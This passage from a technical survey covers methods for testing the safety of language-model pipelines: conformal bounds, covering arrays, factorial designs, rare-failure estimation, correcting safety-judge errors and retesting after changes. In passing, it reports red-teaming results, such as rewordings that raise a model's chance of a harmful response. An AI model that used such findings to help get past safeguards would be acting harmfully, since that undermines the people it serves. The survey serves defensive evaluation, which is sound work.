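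*R-BED* (2026) shows how test evidence for an enforced rule can inform a release decision. In its worked example, an agent issues refunds and a separate authorisation service enforces the limit. The upper bound on the chance that an over-limit refund goes through is 6% per forced attempt, regardless of how often the model would attempt one. The decision is to run a pilot on 5% of support tickets for 30 days. A separate prohibition remains unresolved, and the risk assessment gives no figure for harm from the refund policy itself because nobody has outcome data.

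### Statistical bounds for one configuration

A developer can also calculate an upper bound on the assembled pipeline's failure rate from a sample, without modeling how the pipeline works. *C-RAG* (Kang, Gürel and colleagues, 2024) does this for retrieval pipelines with conformal risk control. It fixes a configuration, such as the number of retrieved examples and the number of responses to generate, measures the average risk on a calibration set, and uses the result to calculate a bound that will be too low with probability at most δ.

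With 1,000 independent requests, 10 unsafe responses and δ = 10%, the formula bounds the average rate of unsafe responses at about 1.8%. If none of the responses are unsafe, the bound is 0.23%. Any single response may still be harmful. A developer choosing among 20 configurations can divide δ by 20 and test each at 0.5%, which makes it unlikely that a bad one passes by luck. The guarantee doesn't cover configurations outside that list.

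The guarantee covers only the risk that the developer measures. *C-RAG* tested Llama-2-7B and defined risk by how little a response overlapped with a reference answer, which is a measure of text quality. The paper also proves that, with high probability, retrieval lowers the bound on risk for a simplified one-layer model with a sufficiently good retriever. This result is consistent with the finding that retrieval made most models less safe, because a harmful response can closely match a reference answer.

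*C-SafeGen* applies the same kind of bound to safety but uses the guard's own score as the measure of risk. The pipeline replaces claims that the guard flags, and the same guard then scores what remains. Harm that the guard misses can pass both steps, so the bound could be very low for an unsafe pipeline. Using human labels or a separate judge for the calibration set would avoid this problem.

The usual guarantee also assumes that the calibration requests and the real ones come from the same distribution. *C-RAG* relaxes this assumption with a bound that holds for any shift up to a chosen Hellinger distance, a measure from 0 to 1 of how much two distributions differ. The distance is 0.1 if one kind of request doubles from 10% to 20% of traffic while the rest keeps its proportions, or if about 2% of traffic is of a kind that the calibration set lacked. With a measured rate of 1%, the formula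 gives a bound of about 6% at a distance of 0.1 and 14% at 0.2, even with unlimited calibration data. The developer has to choose the distance before knowing the real traffic, and an attacker's requests can all be of a kind that the calibration set lacked.

Repeated test cases can make the upper bound on an attack's success rate look much lower than it is. If the 130 runs without a successful attack in *False Floors* were independent, the bound would be 2.8%. But the runs reused a small number of scenarios, and only 10 were informative. With those 10, the bound is 30.8%.

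### Safety as a property of the whole system

Nancy Leveson has long argued that safety is a property of the whole system, because accidents can happen even when every component works as designed. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a similar argument about language models in their 2024 essay *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property*. For example, a model asked to write a persuasive email may have no information about whether the sender will use it for marketing or fraud. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026) reach the conclusion stated in their title, *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*.

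*Using System Theoretic Process Analysis to Advance Safety in LLM-enabled Software Systems* (Schulker, 2024) proposes applying system-theoretic process analysis, Leveson's method of hazard analysis, to a system that answers questions about military orders of more than 100 pages. The analysts start with a loss to prevent and work backwards to the hazardous states that could lead to it and the component behaviours that produce those states. They then identify constraints that would prevent those behaviours.

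Suppose the loss is that a convoy drives onto a closed bridge. The hazard is an answer that leaves out the closure. This could happen if the retriever returns the planned route but not a later amendment, even if the retriever has an excellent relevance score and the model summarises the passages correctly. A suitable constraint is that the retriever must return every amendment to any passage it returns.

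That constraint is also a contract, and a team can check it without running the model. Analysing the whole system is therefore compatible with checking the parts separately, at least when the analysis produces constraints that a supplier can test. Modular checks also let a team trace a broken contract to the part at fault, an advantage that Neumann and Singh's criticism of end-to-end tests makes clear.

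But contracts cover only the hazards that someone has anticipated. In the example of Bob and the bank account, each update could satisfy a sensible contract, but the missing requirement was about both updates together. For harmful content, people may be unable to write a usable contract even for a hazard they anticipate. For example, no supplier of a single part can check the constraint "the response must not help this person do harm".

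## Counting configurations and covering their combinations

When no contract between parts is available, a developer has to test the assembled pipeline, and the parts may allow thousands of different pipelines. Suppose a team is choosing among 5 base models, 3 retrievers, 4 input guards, 4 output guards and 6 prompt templates. The team can also give the model 1, 3, 5 or 10 documents and run it at one of 3 temperatures (a decoding setting that controls how random the responses are). One complete choice of all seven settings is a configuration, and there are

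5 × 3 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 6 × 3 = 17,280

of them. If an end-to-end test of one configuration takes an hour, testing them all takes nearly two years.

Starting from a standard configuration and changing one setting at a time takes only 23 tests, but no test contains two non-standard values. Of the 357 possible pairs of values, such as model B with template 4, these tests cover 153. A better choice of configurations covers all 357 pairs in 30 tests, seven more than changing one setting at a time.

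### Covering arrays

A covering array of strength t is a list of configurations in which every combination of values of any t settings appears at least once. At strength 2, the list covers every pair of values from two different settings, and software engineers call testing with such a list pairwise testing. A short list can cover every pair because each configuration of seven settings contains 21 pairs of values, one for each pair of settings.

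The two settings with the most values set a lower bound on the number of rows in a pairwise array. Here, those settings are the template and the model, which can be combined in 6 × 5 = 30 ways. Each row contains only one of these combinations, so the array needs at least 30 rows, and in this example an array of exactly 30 exists. By the same argument, the three settings with the most values show that covering all triples takes at least 6 × 5 × 4 = 120 rows.

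| Strength | Combinations to cover | Minimum number of configurations |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 357 | 30 |
| 3 | 2,419 | 120 |
| 4 | 9,746 | 480 |
| 5 | 23,352 | 1,920 |
| 6 | 30,816 | 5,760 |

The number of tests needed at a fixed strength grows only with the logarithm of the number of settings (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, 2010). For example, Stöckle, Sammereier and colleagues (2023), in *Better Safe Than Sorry!*, covered all pairs of 507 on/off security rules for Windows with 20 configurations. Higher strength requires many more tests, since each step up multiplies their number by roughly the number of values per setting.

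A 30-row array contains at most 30 × 35 = 1,050 of the 2,419 triples, so it could easily miss a failure that occurs only when three particular values are combined, like the failures Zhang and colleagues found in agent updates.

### Building an array row by row

Many generators use a greedy method that builds one row at a time. The generator starts with the value that appears in the most uncovered pairs. It then fills in the other settings one by one, each time choosing the value that forms the most new pairs with those already in the row. It may build several candidate rows this way and keep the best, and it stops when no uncovered pair is left. The first five rows for the example could be:

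| Model | Retriever | Documents | Input guard | Output guard | Template | Temperature | New pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | R1 | 1 | I1 | O1 | T1 | 0 | 21 |
| B | R2 | 3 | I2 | O2 | T2 | 0.5 | 21 |
| C | R3 | 5 | I3 | O3 | T3 | 1 | 21 |
| D | R1 | 10 | I4 | O4 | T4 | 0.5 | 21 |
| E | R3 | 3 | I1 | O4 | T5 | 1 | 20 |

The fifth row repeats one pair, retriever R3 with temperature 1, and any other fifth row would also repeat at least one. The array now covers 104 pairs. Later rows repeat more and more pairs, and a greedy generator may produce more rows than the minimum because it never revises an earlier choice. For 20 controls with ten values each, a pairwise array needs at least 100 tests, and *Combinatorial Software Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues, 2009) reports one with 180.

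### Forbidden combinations

Some configurations can't run. Suppose input guard I1 reads the retrieved documents, but its context window is too short for ten of them. Forbidding the combination of I1 and ten documents removes 1,080 configurations and leaves 16,200, with 356 pairs to cover.

The generator has to avoid the forbidden pair, I1 with ten documents, while it builds the array. In a 30-row array each combination of model and template appears only once, so deleting any row afterward loses at least one pair that the team still needs.

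The generator also has to identify other pairs that the rules exclude indirectly. Suppose template T6 works only with model E, and the service that hosts model E fixes the temperature at 0. Then T6 can't run at temperature 0.5 or 1, although nobody listed those pairs as forbidden. A generator that didn't exclude these pairs would search for rows that cannot exist.

Forbidden pairs also make the smallest pairwise array harder to find. Serra, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints*, note that the smallest array for on/off settings has a known size, but that the problem becomes NP-hard once some pairs are forbidden, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. According to *SeqTG* (2026), exact methods that treat the whole array as one optimisation problem are too slow for large industrial systems.

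The team should exclude a combination from the test only if the pipeline rejects it. If the software instead silently cuts ten documents to fit I1's window, the combination should stay in the test because users may receive the result.

### How many settings it takes to trigger a software fault

An array of strength t is certain to contain the combination behind a fault only if the fault needs t settings or fewer. The case for small arrays therefore depends on how many conditions real faults need. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, examined 329 error reports from a large NASA system for managing scientific data and counted the conditions each failure required. They compared the results with earlier studies of other software. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei later added a set of network security faults. The table gives the share of failures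 that needed at most the stated number of conditions.

| Conditions | Medical devices | Web browser | Web server | NASA system | Network security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 29% | 42% | 68% | 17% |
| 2 | 97% | 76% | 70% | 93% | 62% |
| 3 | 99% | 95% | 89% | 98% | 87% |
| 4 | 100% | 97% | 96% | 100% | 98% |
| 5 | 100% | 99% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

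A pairwise array would have included the trigger for 62% to 97% of these failures, and no failure needed more than six conditions. But only 109 of the 342 medical device recalls gave enough detail to count the conditions. In the browser and server reports, it was sometimes unclear whether a condition mattered, so some of the higher counts may be too high. A fault that needs seven conditions is also less likely to appear in a database of explained faults, because it occurs rarely and is hard to diagnose, and the counts can't correct for this bias.

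A 2019 tutorial by SBA Research adds further collections, including faults in the MySQL database and the Apache web server, and still reports no failure involving more than six variables. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), where much of this work took place, recommends covering all combinations of four to six factors for strong assurance. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* adds that this doesn't guarantee finding every defect. In the pipeline example, covering all six-factor combinations would require testing at least a third of all configurations, so the advice saves little there.

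Direct evidence also shows that the arrays find faults. *Combinatorial Software Testing* describes ten commercial projects in which one team chose tests by hand and another tested the same application with pairwise arrays. The pairwise teams found 2.4 times as many defects per hour and 13% more in total. Justin Hunter, who ran the comparison, founded a company that sells a tool for this kind of testing. Qin, Cui and colleagues (2026) did a more independent check in *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, using 295,624 sets of tests for open-source programs. They conclude that the share of value combinations a set covers is a valid predictor of how many faults it detects.

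### Whether the pattern holds for language models

Kuhn, Kacker and Lei suggest why so few conditions matter. Programs contain branches, where the values of certain variables determine which code runs next. In 7,685 branching conditions from aircraft software, 74% depended on one variable and 94% on at most two. If a fault is in the code that a branch leads to, only that branch's variables need particular values for the program to reach it.

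A pipeline contains ordinary code of this kind, such as the code that cuts documents to fit a context window, and faults there may well follow the pattern. But the base model has no such list of conditions. Its response can depend on the whole input at once, including the wording of the template, the order of the documents and the tone of the request. Nobody has collected fault data for language-model pipelines comparable to the table above, so a team that chooses strength 2 or 3 is relying on a result about other software. Stöckle and colleagues had the same problem with security rules and assumed that no failure would need more than six of them, which they called a strong assumption.

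In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) tested covering arrays directly on four models that answer questions about images. They altered each image in five ways, such as blurring it, and each question in five ways, such as adding typing errors, with four strengths for each alteration. The type and strength of the image and question alterations make four settings, with 400 combinations per question. Wan and Wang ran all 400, so they knew which failures a smaller test would miss.

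The next analysis covers only the questions that a model answered correctly with no alteration and with each alteration on its own. The two Qwen models answered between 26% and 29% of these questions incorrectly under at least one combination of alterations. The table compares three ways of choosing 25 combinations to test.

| Choice of 25 combinations | Share of affected questions found (Qwen models) |
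|---|---|
| Pairwise covering array | 53–57% |
| Both alterations at full strength | 65–68% |
| Order learned from other models' failures | about 80% |

The array includes blur with typing errors, but at only one of the 16 possible combinations of strengths. That wasn't enough, because an affected question failed, on average, under fewer than ten of the 400 combinations. Using full-strength alterations worked better, presumably because stronger alterations cause more errors, which the array's design does not take into account.

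This test measured accuracy, not safety, and its settings changed the request instead of the pipeline's parts. It also counted each question separately. A team testing a pipeline would send many requests through each row and average the results, so it wouldn't depend on the array to find the worst combination for each request. Still, the result suggests adding extra rows for combinations the team already suspects, such as the least safe model with the most documents.

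Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026), in *STELLAR*, also found that a targeted method did better. They described test requests by features such as topic, tone and spelling mistakes, and had a language model write a request for each chosen combination. Their method repeatedly recombines the features of the requests that came closest to causing a failure. They tested it on models answering harmful requests and on two in-car assistants with retrieval, one of them an industrial system from BMW. It exposed on average 2.5 times as many failures as the alternatives, which included random and combinatorial testing. But a search that concentrates on failures can't estimate how common they are, and it may leave some regions untested. With a covering array, the team at least knows which combinations it has tried.

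*TestifAI* (2026) argues more generally that covering combinations does not predict how a model will behave under larger, untested combinations.

### Failures that are rare and random

The method also assumes that a fault appears whenever its combination is present. In ordinary software this is often true, so one test per row is enough. But a pipeline with a bad combination may still respond safely to most harmful requests.

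Suppose most configurations give unsafe responses to 0.5% of harmful requests, and model E with template T5 raises this to 3%. If the team sends 100 requests through each of 30 rows, the row with that pair has a 95% chance of producing at least one unsafe response. Each of the other 29 rows has a 39% chance, so about eleven of them will look faulty too. The team therefore has to compare failure rates instead of recording a pass or a fail, and with failures this rare each row needs many requests. Such an experiment can be large even when the outcome is common. *TCARD* (2026) tested 21 of the 455 prompts that combine 3 of 15 optional instructions, and ran each on the same 200 mathematics problems, for a total of 4,200 responses.

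Randomness also makes it harder to find the cause of a failure. When a row fails, any of its 21 pairs could be the cause. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei describe an elimination rule that clears any combination that also appears in a passing test. When failures are random, a dangerous pair may pass by luck and be wrongly cleared. In a 30-row array, model E appears with template T5 only once, so no other row can clear that pair. The team would have to change the failing row one setting at a time and see when the failure rate falls.

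In *The Relationship between Software Bug Type and Number of Factors Involved in Failures*, Ratliff, Kuhn and colleagues (2016) found signs that hard-to-reproduce bugs need more interacting factors on average than easily reproduced ones. This is only a weak reason to prefer strength 3 to strength 2, because sampling at a high temperature is a different source of randomness from those in ordinary software.

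### Guards that hide the rest of a row

A row can include a pair of values but barely test them together. If input guard I2 blocks 95 of 100 harmful requests, only five reach the model, so the row provides almost no evidence about how the model behaves with the row's template.

A team can avoid this by logging each guard's verdict during the test without blocking anything. Every request then reaches the model, and the team calculates afterwards what each guard would have stopped. This works only for guards that block and do nothing else.

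It also makes the test much smaller. All four input guards and all four output guards can judge the same requests and responses, so a single run covers 16 combinations of guards. Only the other five settings affect what the model writes, and they have 1,080 combinations, compared with 17,280 when the guards are included. A pairwise array for those five settings still needs 30 rows, but with the guards' verdicts it covers 480 configurations. Every pair of values from the five settings appears with every combination of guards. The extra computation is eight guard verdicts per request, which is usually small if the guards are much smaller than the base model.

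### Coverage of settings and coverage of requests

A team could cover every pair of settings by running all 30 rows with requests about weapons, and still learn nothing about privacy. The requests vary in at least as many ways as the pipeline does. Sorokin and colleagues used 5,600 combinations of request features in their safety test. Combining those with the 17,280 configurations would give almost 97 million cases.

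The simplest remedy is to send the same varied set of requests through every row. Each kind of request is then tested with every pair of settings, and differences between rows can't come from differences in the requests. If that requires too many runs, the team can treat the kind of request as an eighth setting. With 16 kinds, the number of configurations rises to 276,480, but the minimum number of rows in a pairwise array rises only to 16 × 6 = 96.

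Either way, the team has to decide in advance which kinds of request to distinguish, and requests of the same kind can still get very different responses. *RACC* (2026) proposes measuring variety inside the model instead. It looks for safety-related concepts in the model's activations and counts how many pairs of them the test requests activate together. It also groups requests into clusters based on a calibration set and counts how many clusters the test reaches. If the calibration set lacks some kind of harmful request, that kind has no cluster of its own, so the test could omit it and still reach every cluster.

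## Sampling configurations and estimating rare failures

A covering array guarantees that certain combinations of settings are tested, but it does not show how often the untested configurations fail or which settings cause the failures. To learn either of these things, a team has to choose its configurations differently.

### Random samples and samples weighted by use

Suppose a team draws 59 of the 17,280 configurations at random, tests each one, and all 59 pass. If 5% or more of all configurations would fail this test, the chance of 59 passes would be at most 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. The team can therefore say with 95% confidence that at least 95% of the configurations would pass. The calculation doesn't depend on how the parts interact, and 59 tests would also be enough for a million configurations.

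The result gives almost no information about the worst configuration. Five per cent of 17,280 is 864, so hundreds of dangerous configurations could remain, and any particular one had a 0.3% chance of being in the sample. Random draws can also miss a whole combination, such as model E with template T5. One configuration in 30 has that pair, and 59 draws have about a 14% chance of missing it, whereas the 30-row array always includes it.

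A random sample also gives every configuration the same weight, although most users may encounter only a few of them. Suppose an organisation runs three versions of its assistant, which receive 70%, 25% and 5% of the traffic and have unsafe response rates of 0.2%, 0.5% and 4%. The rate across all users is

0.70 × 0.2% + 0.25 × 0.5% + 0.05 × 4% ≈ 0.47%,

and the least-used version accounts for 43% of the unsafe responses. To estimate such a total, the team can use a stratified sample, which tests each version separately and weights the results by traffic. Splitting the tests in proportion to traffic would give the riskiest version only 5% of them. The most precise split is proportional to traffic × √(p(1 − p)), where p is a rough guess at each version's rate, and it gives that version about 17%.

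### Factorial designs and the logistic model

To find out which settings cause failures, a team can fit a logistic model to the results. In the simplest case each setting has two values, coded −1 and +1, and

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ βᵢxᵢ + Σ βᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ.

Here p is a configuration's unsafe response rate and xᵢ is the value of setting i. The first sum contains a main effect for each setting, and the second contains a term for each pair of settings. A nonzero βᵢⱼ means that settings i and j interact on the log-odds scale.

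Five such settings give 32 configurations and 16 coefficients (one constant, five main effects and ten pairwise interactions). A fractional factorial design runs only a chosen subset of the configurations, such as the 16 in which the five codes multiply to +1. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) uses this design to study five changes to the training of small language models, with two training runs per configuration. The repeats are needed to estimate the noise, because 16 coefficients fit 16 results exactly.

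Running half the configurations makes some effects indistinguishable. Suppose the settings x₁ to x₅ are retrieval, template, input guard, output guard and temperature. Since x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅ = 1 in every row, x₁x₂ always equals x₃x₄x₅. The estimate for the interaction between retrieval and template is therefore the sum of that effect and the three-way interaction among the two guards and temperature. Each main effect is also mixed with a four-way interaction. Analysts usually assume that higher-order effects are small, but some of the agent updates described earlier caused harm only when three were combined.

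Testing a smaller fraction of the possible configurations makes more effects indistinguishable from one another. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) describes a test of four on/off components in eight of the 16 possible configurations. This design separates the main effects from two-way interactions, but the interaction of any two components can't be distinguished from that of the other two. The researchers also ran the configuration that the main effects predicted to be best, which was not among the eight, and this is a sensible check on any fitted model.

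Settings with more than two values need many more coefficients. The example pipeline has 22 coefficients for main effects and 204 for pairs, or 227 with the constant. A 30-row covering array contains every pair of values, but 30 rows are too few to estimate 204 pairwise coefficients.

Levy, Shlomov and Choshen (2026), in *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, ran a study of this size on retrieval pipelines, but measured retrieval quality and the faithfulness of answers to the documents, not safety. Their eight stages allowed 30,720 configurations and required 232 coefficients. A program selected 242 configurations by starting from a random set and swapping one at a time to make the estimates more precise. They completed only 167 of these, because they dropped 63 after a small test suggested that one method was not worth its cost, and another 12 failed to finish. That left too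 few to estimate all the pairwise terms together, so they tested the pairs of stages one at a time. A team planning a similar safety study should allow for lost runs.

The results still show that adding up separate effects can be misleading. Three changes that each improved retrieval on their own would have raised its quality by 47% if their effects had added up, but the pipeline that combined them raised it by 17%. For faithfulness, adding the separate effects gave a predicted gain of 28%, and the best pipeline gained 32%. Levy and colleagues spent about $5,200 on model calls.

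Rare failures also make the logistic model harder to fit. If no configuration with a certain guard produces an unsafe response, the best-fitting coefficient for that guard is minus infinity. The team then needs to test more requests or use a fitting method that penalises extreme coefficients.

### Searching for the worst configuration

Once a team has fitted a model, it can predict the failure rates of all 17,280 configurations, test those with the highest predicted rates, refit the model and repeat. A fitted model that stands in for expensive tests is called a surrogate. This search usually finds dangerous configurations more effectively than random sampling. But a surrogate with only pairwise terms cannot predict a failure that requires a combination of three settings, so the search may never test the configurations that have it.

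The failure rate during the search can be much higher than the average over all configurations. Suppose 1% of configurations give unsafe responses to 10% of harmful requests, and the other 99% give them to 0.5%. The average failure rate is about 0.6%. If the search spends half its runs on the less safe configurations, 5.25% of its runs will end in an unsafe response, nearly nine times the average.

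If a search favours some configurations, a team can correct for this by giving their results less weight, provided it knows how likely the search was to choose each configuration. Weighting can't account for configurations that had no chance of being chosen, so a search that must also produce an average should make some of its choices at random.

### How many requests each configuration needs

If 300 independent requests produce no unsafe responses, the team can say with 95% confidence that the configuration's unsafe-response rate is below about 1%, because (1 − 0.01)³⁰⁰ is just under 5%. More generally, the 95% upper bound after n requests without a failure is about 3/n.

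| Unsafe response rate to rule out | Requests needed, if none fails |
|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

A single failure in 300 requests raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 1.6%. Estimating a rate precisely takes far more requests than bounding it. *FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) simulates how the fairness of systems such as loan approval changes over time and ranks the settings by their influence on it. It repeats each simulation until the margin of error is below 5% of the average. For an unsafe response rate of 1%, the same rule would require about 152,000 requests per configuration.

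Testing 30 configurations with 300 requests each takes 9,000 runs, compared with about 5.2 million for all 17,280. The 1% bound applies to each tested configuration separately. For all 30 bounds to hold together with 95% confidence, the team must either accept a bound of 2.1% for each configuration or keep the 1% bound and send 637 requests through each.

If every run used a new request and a newly drawn configuration, the team could pool the runs and conclude from 9,000 without a failure that the average failure rate is below 3/9,000, or 0.033%. Even then, five of the 17,280 configurations could fail on every request without pushing the average above 0.033%. If the team sends the same 300 requests through 30 configurations, the results are not independent. In the extreme case, where a request that fails in one configuration fails in all of them, the 9,000 runs provide no more information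 about new requests than 300 would.

Requests can also resemble one another. *RACC* makes it a basic requirement that near-duplicate prompts not increase a test set's measured coverage. By the same reasoning, ten rewordings each of 30 questions provide less information than 300 independent requests, but more than the 30 questions alone if the model responds differently to each wording.

### Estimating very rare failures

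A failure with probability μ appears about once in 1/μ ordinary runs, as *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) notes, so sampling is slow when μ is one in 10,000. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, show how to do it with fewer samples. They alter a model's internal activations to make an unsafe version, generate responses with that version, and weight each one by how much likelier the original model was to write it:

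estimated rate = (1/k) Σ [p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)] × h(xᵢ).

Here k is the number of responses, p(xᵢ) and q(xᵢ) are the probabilities of response xᵢ under the original and the unsafe model, and h(xᵢ) is 1 if the response is harmful and 0 if not. Suppose 10 of 500 responses are harmful, and each of those 10 is 200 times less likely under the original model than under the unsafe one. The estimate is then 10 × (1/200) / 500, or one in 10,000. In their tests, the method matched ordinary sampling using a twentieth to a tenth as many samples.

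Models that look equally safe can differ in their rare failures. When Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B gave their most likely response, each responded harmfully to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests. After 10,000 samples per request, Llama had given at least one harmful response to 74.0% of the requests and Qwen to 63.9%.

Angell and colleagues also had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to defeat the safety training. Rewording one request raised Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful response from about one in a million to 19%. Sampling one wording thousands of times therefore gives a precise estimate for that wording only, and a team may learn more by varying the requests.

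The method requires access to the model's weights, and Angell and colleagues applied it only to standalone models. With an open model, a team could extend it to an output guard by setting h to 1 only for harmful responses that the guard passes. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) proposes an alternative that doesn't need an unsafe version of the model. It samples from the original model and, during generation, shifts effort towards the partial responses that look most informative.

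### Comparing configurations on the same requests

Requests differ greatly in difficulty. In the study of seven safeguards, Alotaibi and Ahmed estimated that the choice of request accounted for 69% of the variance in whether an attempt succeeded, on the log-odds scale. Two configurations tested on different requests may therefore score differently only because one received harder requests. Sending both the same requests removes this problem and makes the comparison more precise.

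The test of the perturbation aggregator, which lowered the rate of harmful responses from 74% to 65%, shows how pairing attempts makes the estimate more precise. Of 300 matched attempts, 43 succeeded only without the aggregator and 15 only with it. The other 242 had the same outcome both times and give no information about the difference. If the aggregator had no effect, each of the 58 that changed would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 43 to 15 would have a probability of 0.0003 (McNemar's test). The margin of error on the difference is about 5 percentage points, compared with 7 if the pairing is ignored. An unpaired comparison would need more than twice as many attempts to match that precision. The p-value is probably somewhat too small, because the 300 attempts were three rounds of the same 100 requests.

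With more than two configurations, the team can give each request its own term in the logistic model. *The Personalization Paradox* (2025) compares assistants using a linear model with a term for each question.

Interactions are harder to measure than simple differences because the noise from four configurations adds up. In the earlier example, the rates were 1%, 2%, 3% and 12%, and the interaction was 8 percentage points. With 300 separate requests for each configuration, the margin of error is about 4.6 points, so the team would probably detect it. If the fourth rate were 5%, the interaction would be one point, and the team would need about 4,100 requests per configuration just to reduce the margin of error to one point. Using the same requests for every configuration usually helps here too.

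### Picking the best of many

A team that tests many configurations and releases the one with the fewest failures tends to overestimate its safety. Suppose 30 configurations all have a true failure rate of 2%, and the team tests each on a separate set of 300 requests. There is an 84% chance that at least one produces two or fewer failures, an observed failure rate of 0.67% or lower.

*SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimates that this effect inflated the top scores in public rankings of language models by 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points across 14 benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, the estimate was 0.9 points, and seven of the 13 new records in 2025 beat the previous record by less than that.

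The simplest remedy is to choose the configuration on one set of requests and report its rate on another. The same precaution applies to a search, because it reuses the test requests at every step. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, recommend fixing a shortlist when the search ends, then repeatedly splitting a separate pool of test items, using one part to choose from the shortlist and the other to score.

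Claims that one configuration beats another also need a stricter significance threshold. Comparing 29 alternatives with the current configuration at the usual 5% level would produce about 1.5 false positives on average, even if none of them truly differed from it. Dividing 5% by 29 gives a threshold of 0.17%, which the aggregator's p-value of 0.0003 would still meet.

### When the safety judge is wrong

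All these calculations assume that the judge's labels are correct. Indira Saravanan and Fraser compared their three safety classifiers using Cohen's κ, which is 0 when two judges agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. The three pairs scored 0.47, 0.48 and 0.66. Overall, the classifiers flagged similar shares of responses, from 14% to 20%, but on fraud ShieldGemma flagged 0.2% and WildGuard 16.2%. A team that tested mainly fraud requests could reach opposite conclusions depending on which of these two judges it used.

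A single judge can also give the same text different labels. When Alotaibi and Ahmed sent the same text to one judge twice, the harm label changed in 4.7% of 6,474 pairs, even at temperature zero. They therefore judged each distinct response five times and used the majority label. This removes much of the random variation, but it can't correct a judge that makes the same mistake every time.

Let s be the share of harmful responses that the judge flags, and f the share of harmless ones that it flags by mistake. If the true rate is p, then

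measured rate = s × p + f × (1 − p).

When failures are rare, the second term dominates. If the true rate is 0.01% and f is 0.1%, there will be about ten false alarms for every real failure.

If the judge's sensitivity s and false-positive rate f are the same for every configuration, judge error multiplies an additive interaction by s − f, which shrinks the interaction but cannot create one. On the multiplicative scale, even a constant f can create an interaction. If s and f vary between configurations, either scale can mislead. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) warns that a judge's error rates depend on its input, so they do not generally carry over from one agent to another.

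In the table below, the judge normally flags 80% of harmful responses and 2% of harmless ones. In the first case, responses written with both retrieval and the new template quote alarming passages, and the judge flags 7% of harmless responses. In the second, the same combination produces long, hedged responses, and the judge flags only 40% of harmful responses.

| | First case, true | First case, measured | Second case, true | Second case, measured |
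|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither change | 1% | 2.8% | 1% | 2.8% |
| Retrieval | 2% | 3.6% | 2% | 3.6% |
| New template | 3% | 4.3% | 3% | 4.3% |
| Both | 4% | 9.9% | 12% | 6.6% |
| Additive interaction (points) | 0 | 4.8 | 8 | 1.4 |

The judge creates an interaction in the first case and hides most of one in the second. More requests would only make the wrong figures more precise. In one comparison of models in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), confidence intervals that ignored a large judge bias never contained the true value.

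Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend solving the formula above for p:

corrected rate = (measured rate − f) / (s − f).

People label a sample of responses to estimate s and f, and the confidence interval accounts for the uncertainty in both. The correction still works if the share of harmful responses differs between the labelled sample and the test, as long as s and f are the same in both. If s and f vary between configurations, as in the table, each configuration needs its own labelled sample.

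When failures are rare, correcting for the judge's errors takes many human labels. Estimating a false-alarm rate f of 2% to within half a percentage point takes about 3,000 responses that people have labelled harmless, and an error of half a point is as large as many of the unsafe response rates a team would want to measure. Having people check every response the judge flags may take less work. If the judge flags 3% of 9,000 responses, people can remove the false alarms by reading 270. The team still has to read a sample of the unflagged responses to look for misses, and finding none in 300 only shows that fewer than about 1% of the unflagged responses are harmful.

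### What to retest after a change

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends keeping a fixed set of test cases and running it whenever the model, the prompt template or the retrieval ranking changes, and after major updates to the documents. The team compares the results of each run with previous ones to look for problems such as weakened refusals. It can avoid some of this work by reusing stored inputs and outputs, as in the earlier example of a new output guard. The table assumes that the guards only block and that the input guard reads only the request.

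| Changed part | What to run again | What remains usable |
|---|---|---|
| Safety judge | The new judge on all stored responses, including those from the old configuration | All responses |
| Output guard | The new guard on stored responses | All responses |
| Input guard | The new guard on all requests, then the later parts on requests that only the old guard blocked | Responses to requests that both guards pass |
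| Base model or template | The model and everything after it | Retrieved documents and input guard verdicts |
| Retriever or documents | The retriever and everything after it | Input guard verdicts |

Changing any part that affects the responses also means checking the judge's error rates again.

The covering array limits how many configurations the team has to repeat. Model A appears in six of the array's 30 rows, once with each template. Replacing it with a new model F in those rows covers every pair that involves F. At 300 requests per row, this takes 1,800 runs instead of the 9,000 needed for the full array. A new template needs only five rows. *RTP-LLM* (2026), which describes Alibaba's software for running language models, reports a similar routine. After changing a shared component, the engineers test the configurations that depend on it, and they test more widely before a release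 to catch interactions.

A retest with 300 requests can easily miss a small rise in the failure rate. If the old configuration had no failures and the new one has three, McNemar's test gives p = 0.25. The p-value falls below 0.05 only with at least six new failures, or 2% of requests. Failures may also be concentrated in one kind of request, where an overall average would hide them. *CASPER* (2026) takes up an earlier proposal to look for changes in groups of related test cases, since single cases vary too much and averages are too coarse.

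Differences in wording between runs are weak evidence of a real change. When Alotaibi and Ahmed reran 700 prompts with settings that should have given identical responses, 6.3% of the responses differed, apparently because the software had grouped the prompts differently for processing. The team should therefore compare failure rates rather than the wording of responses.

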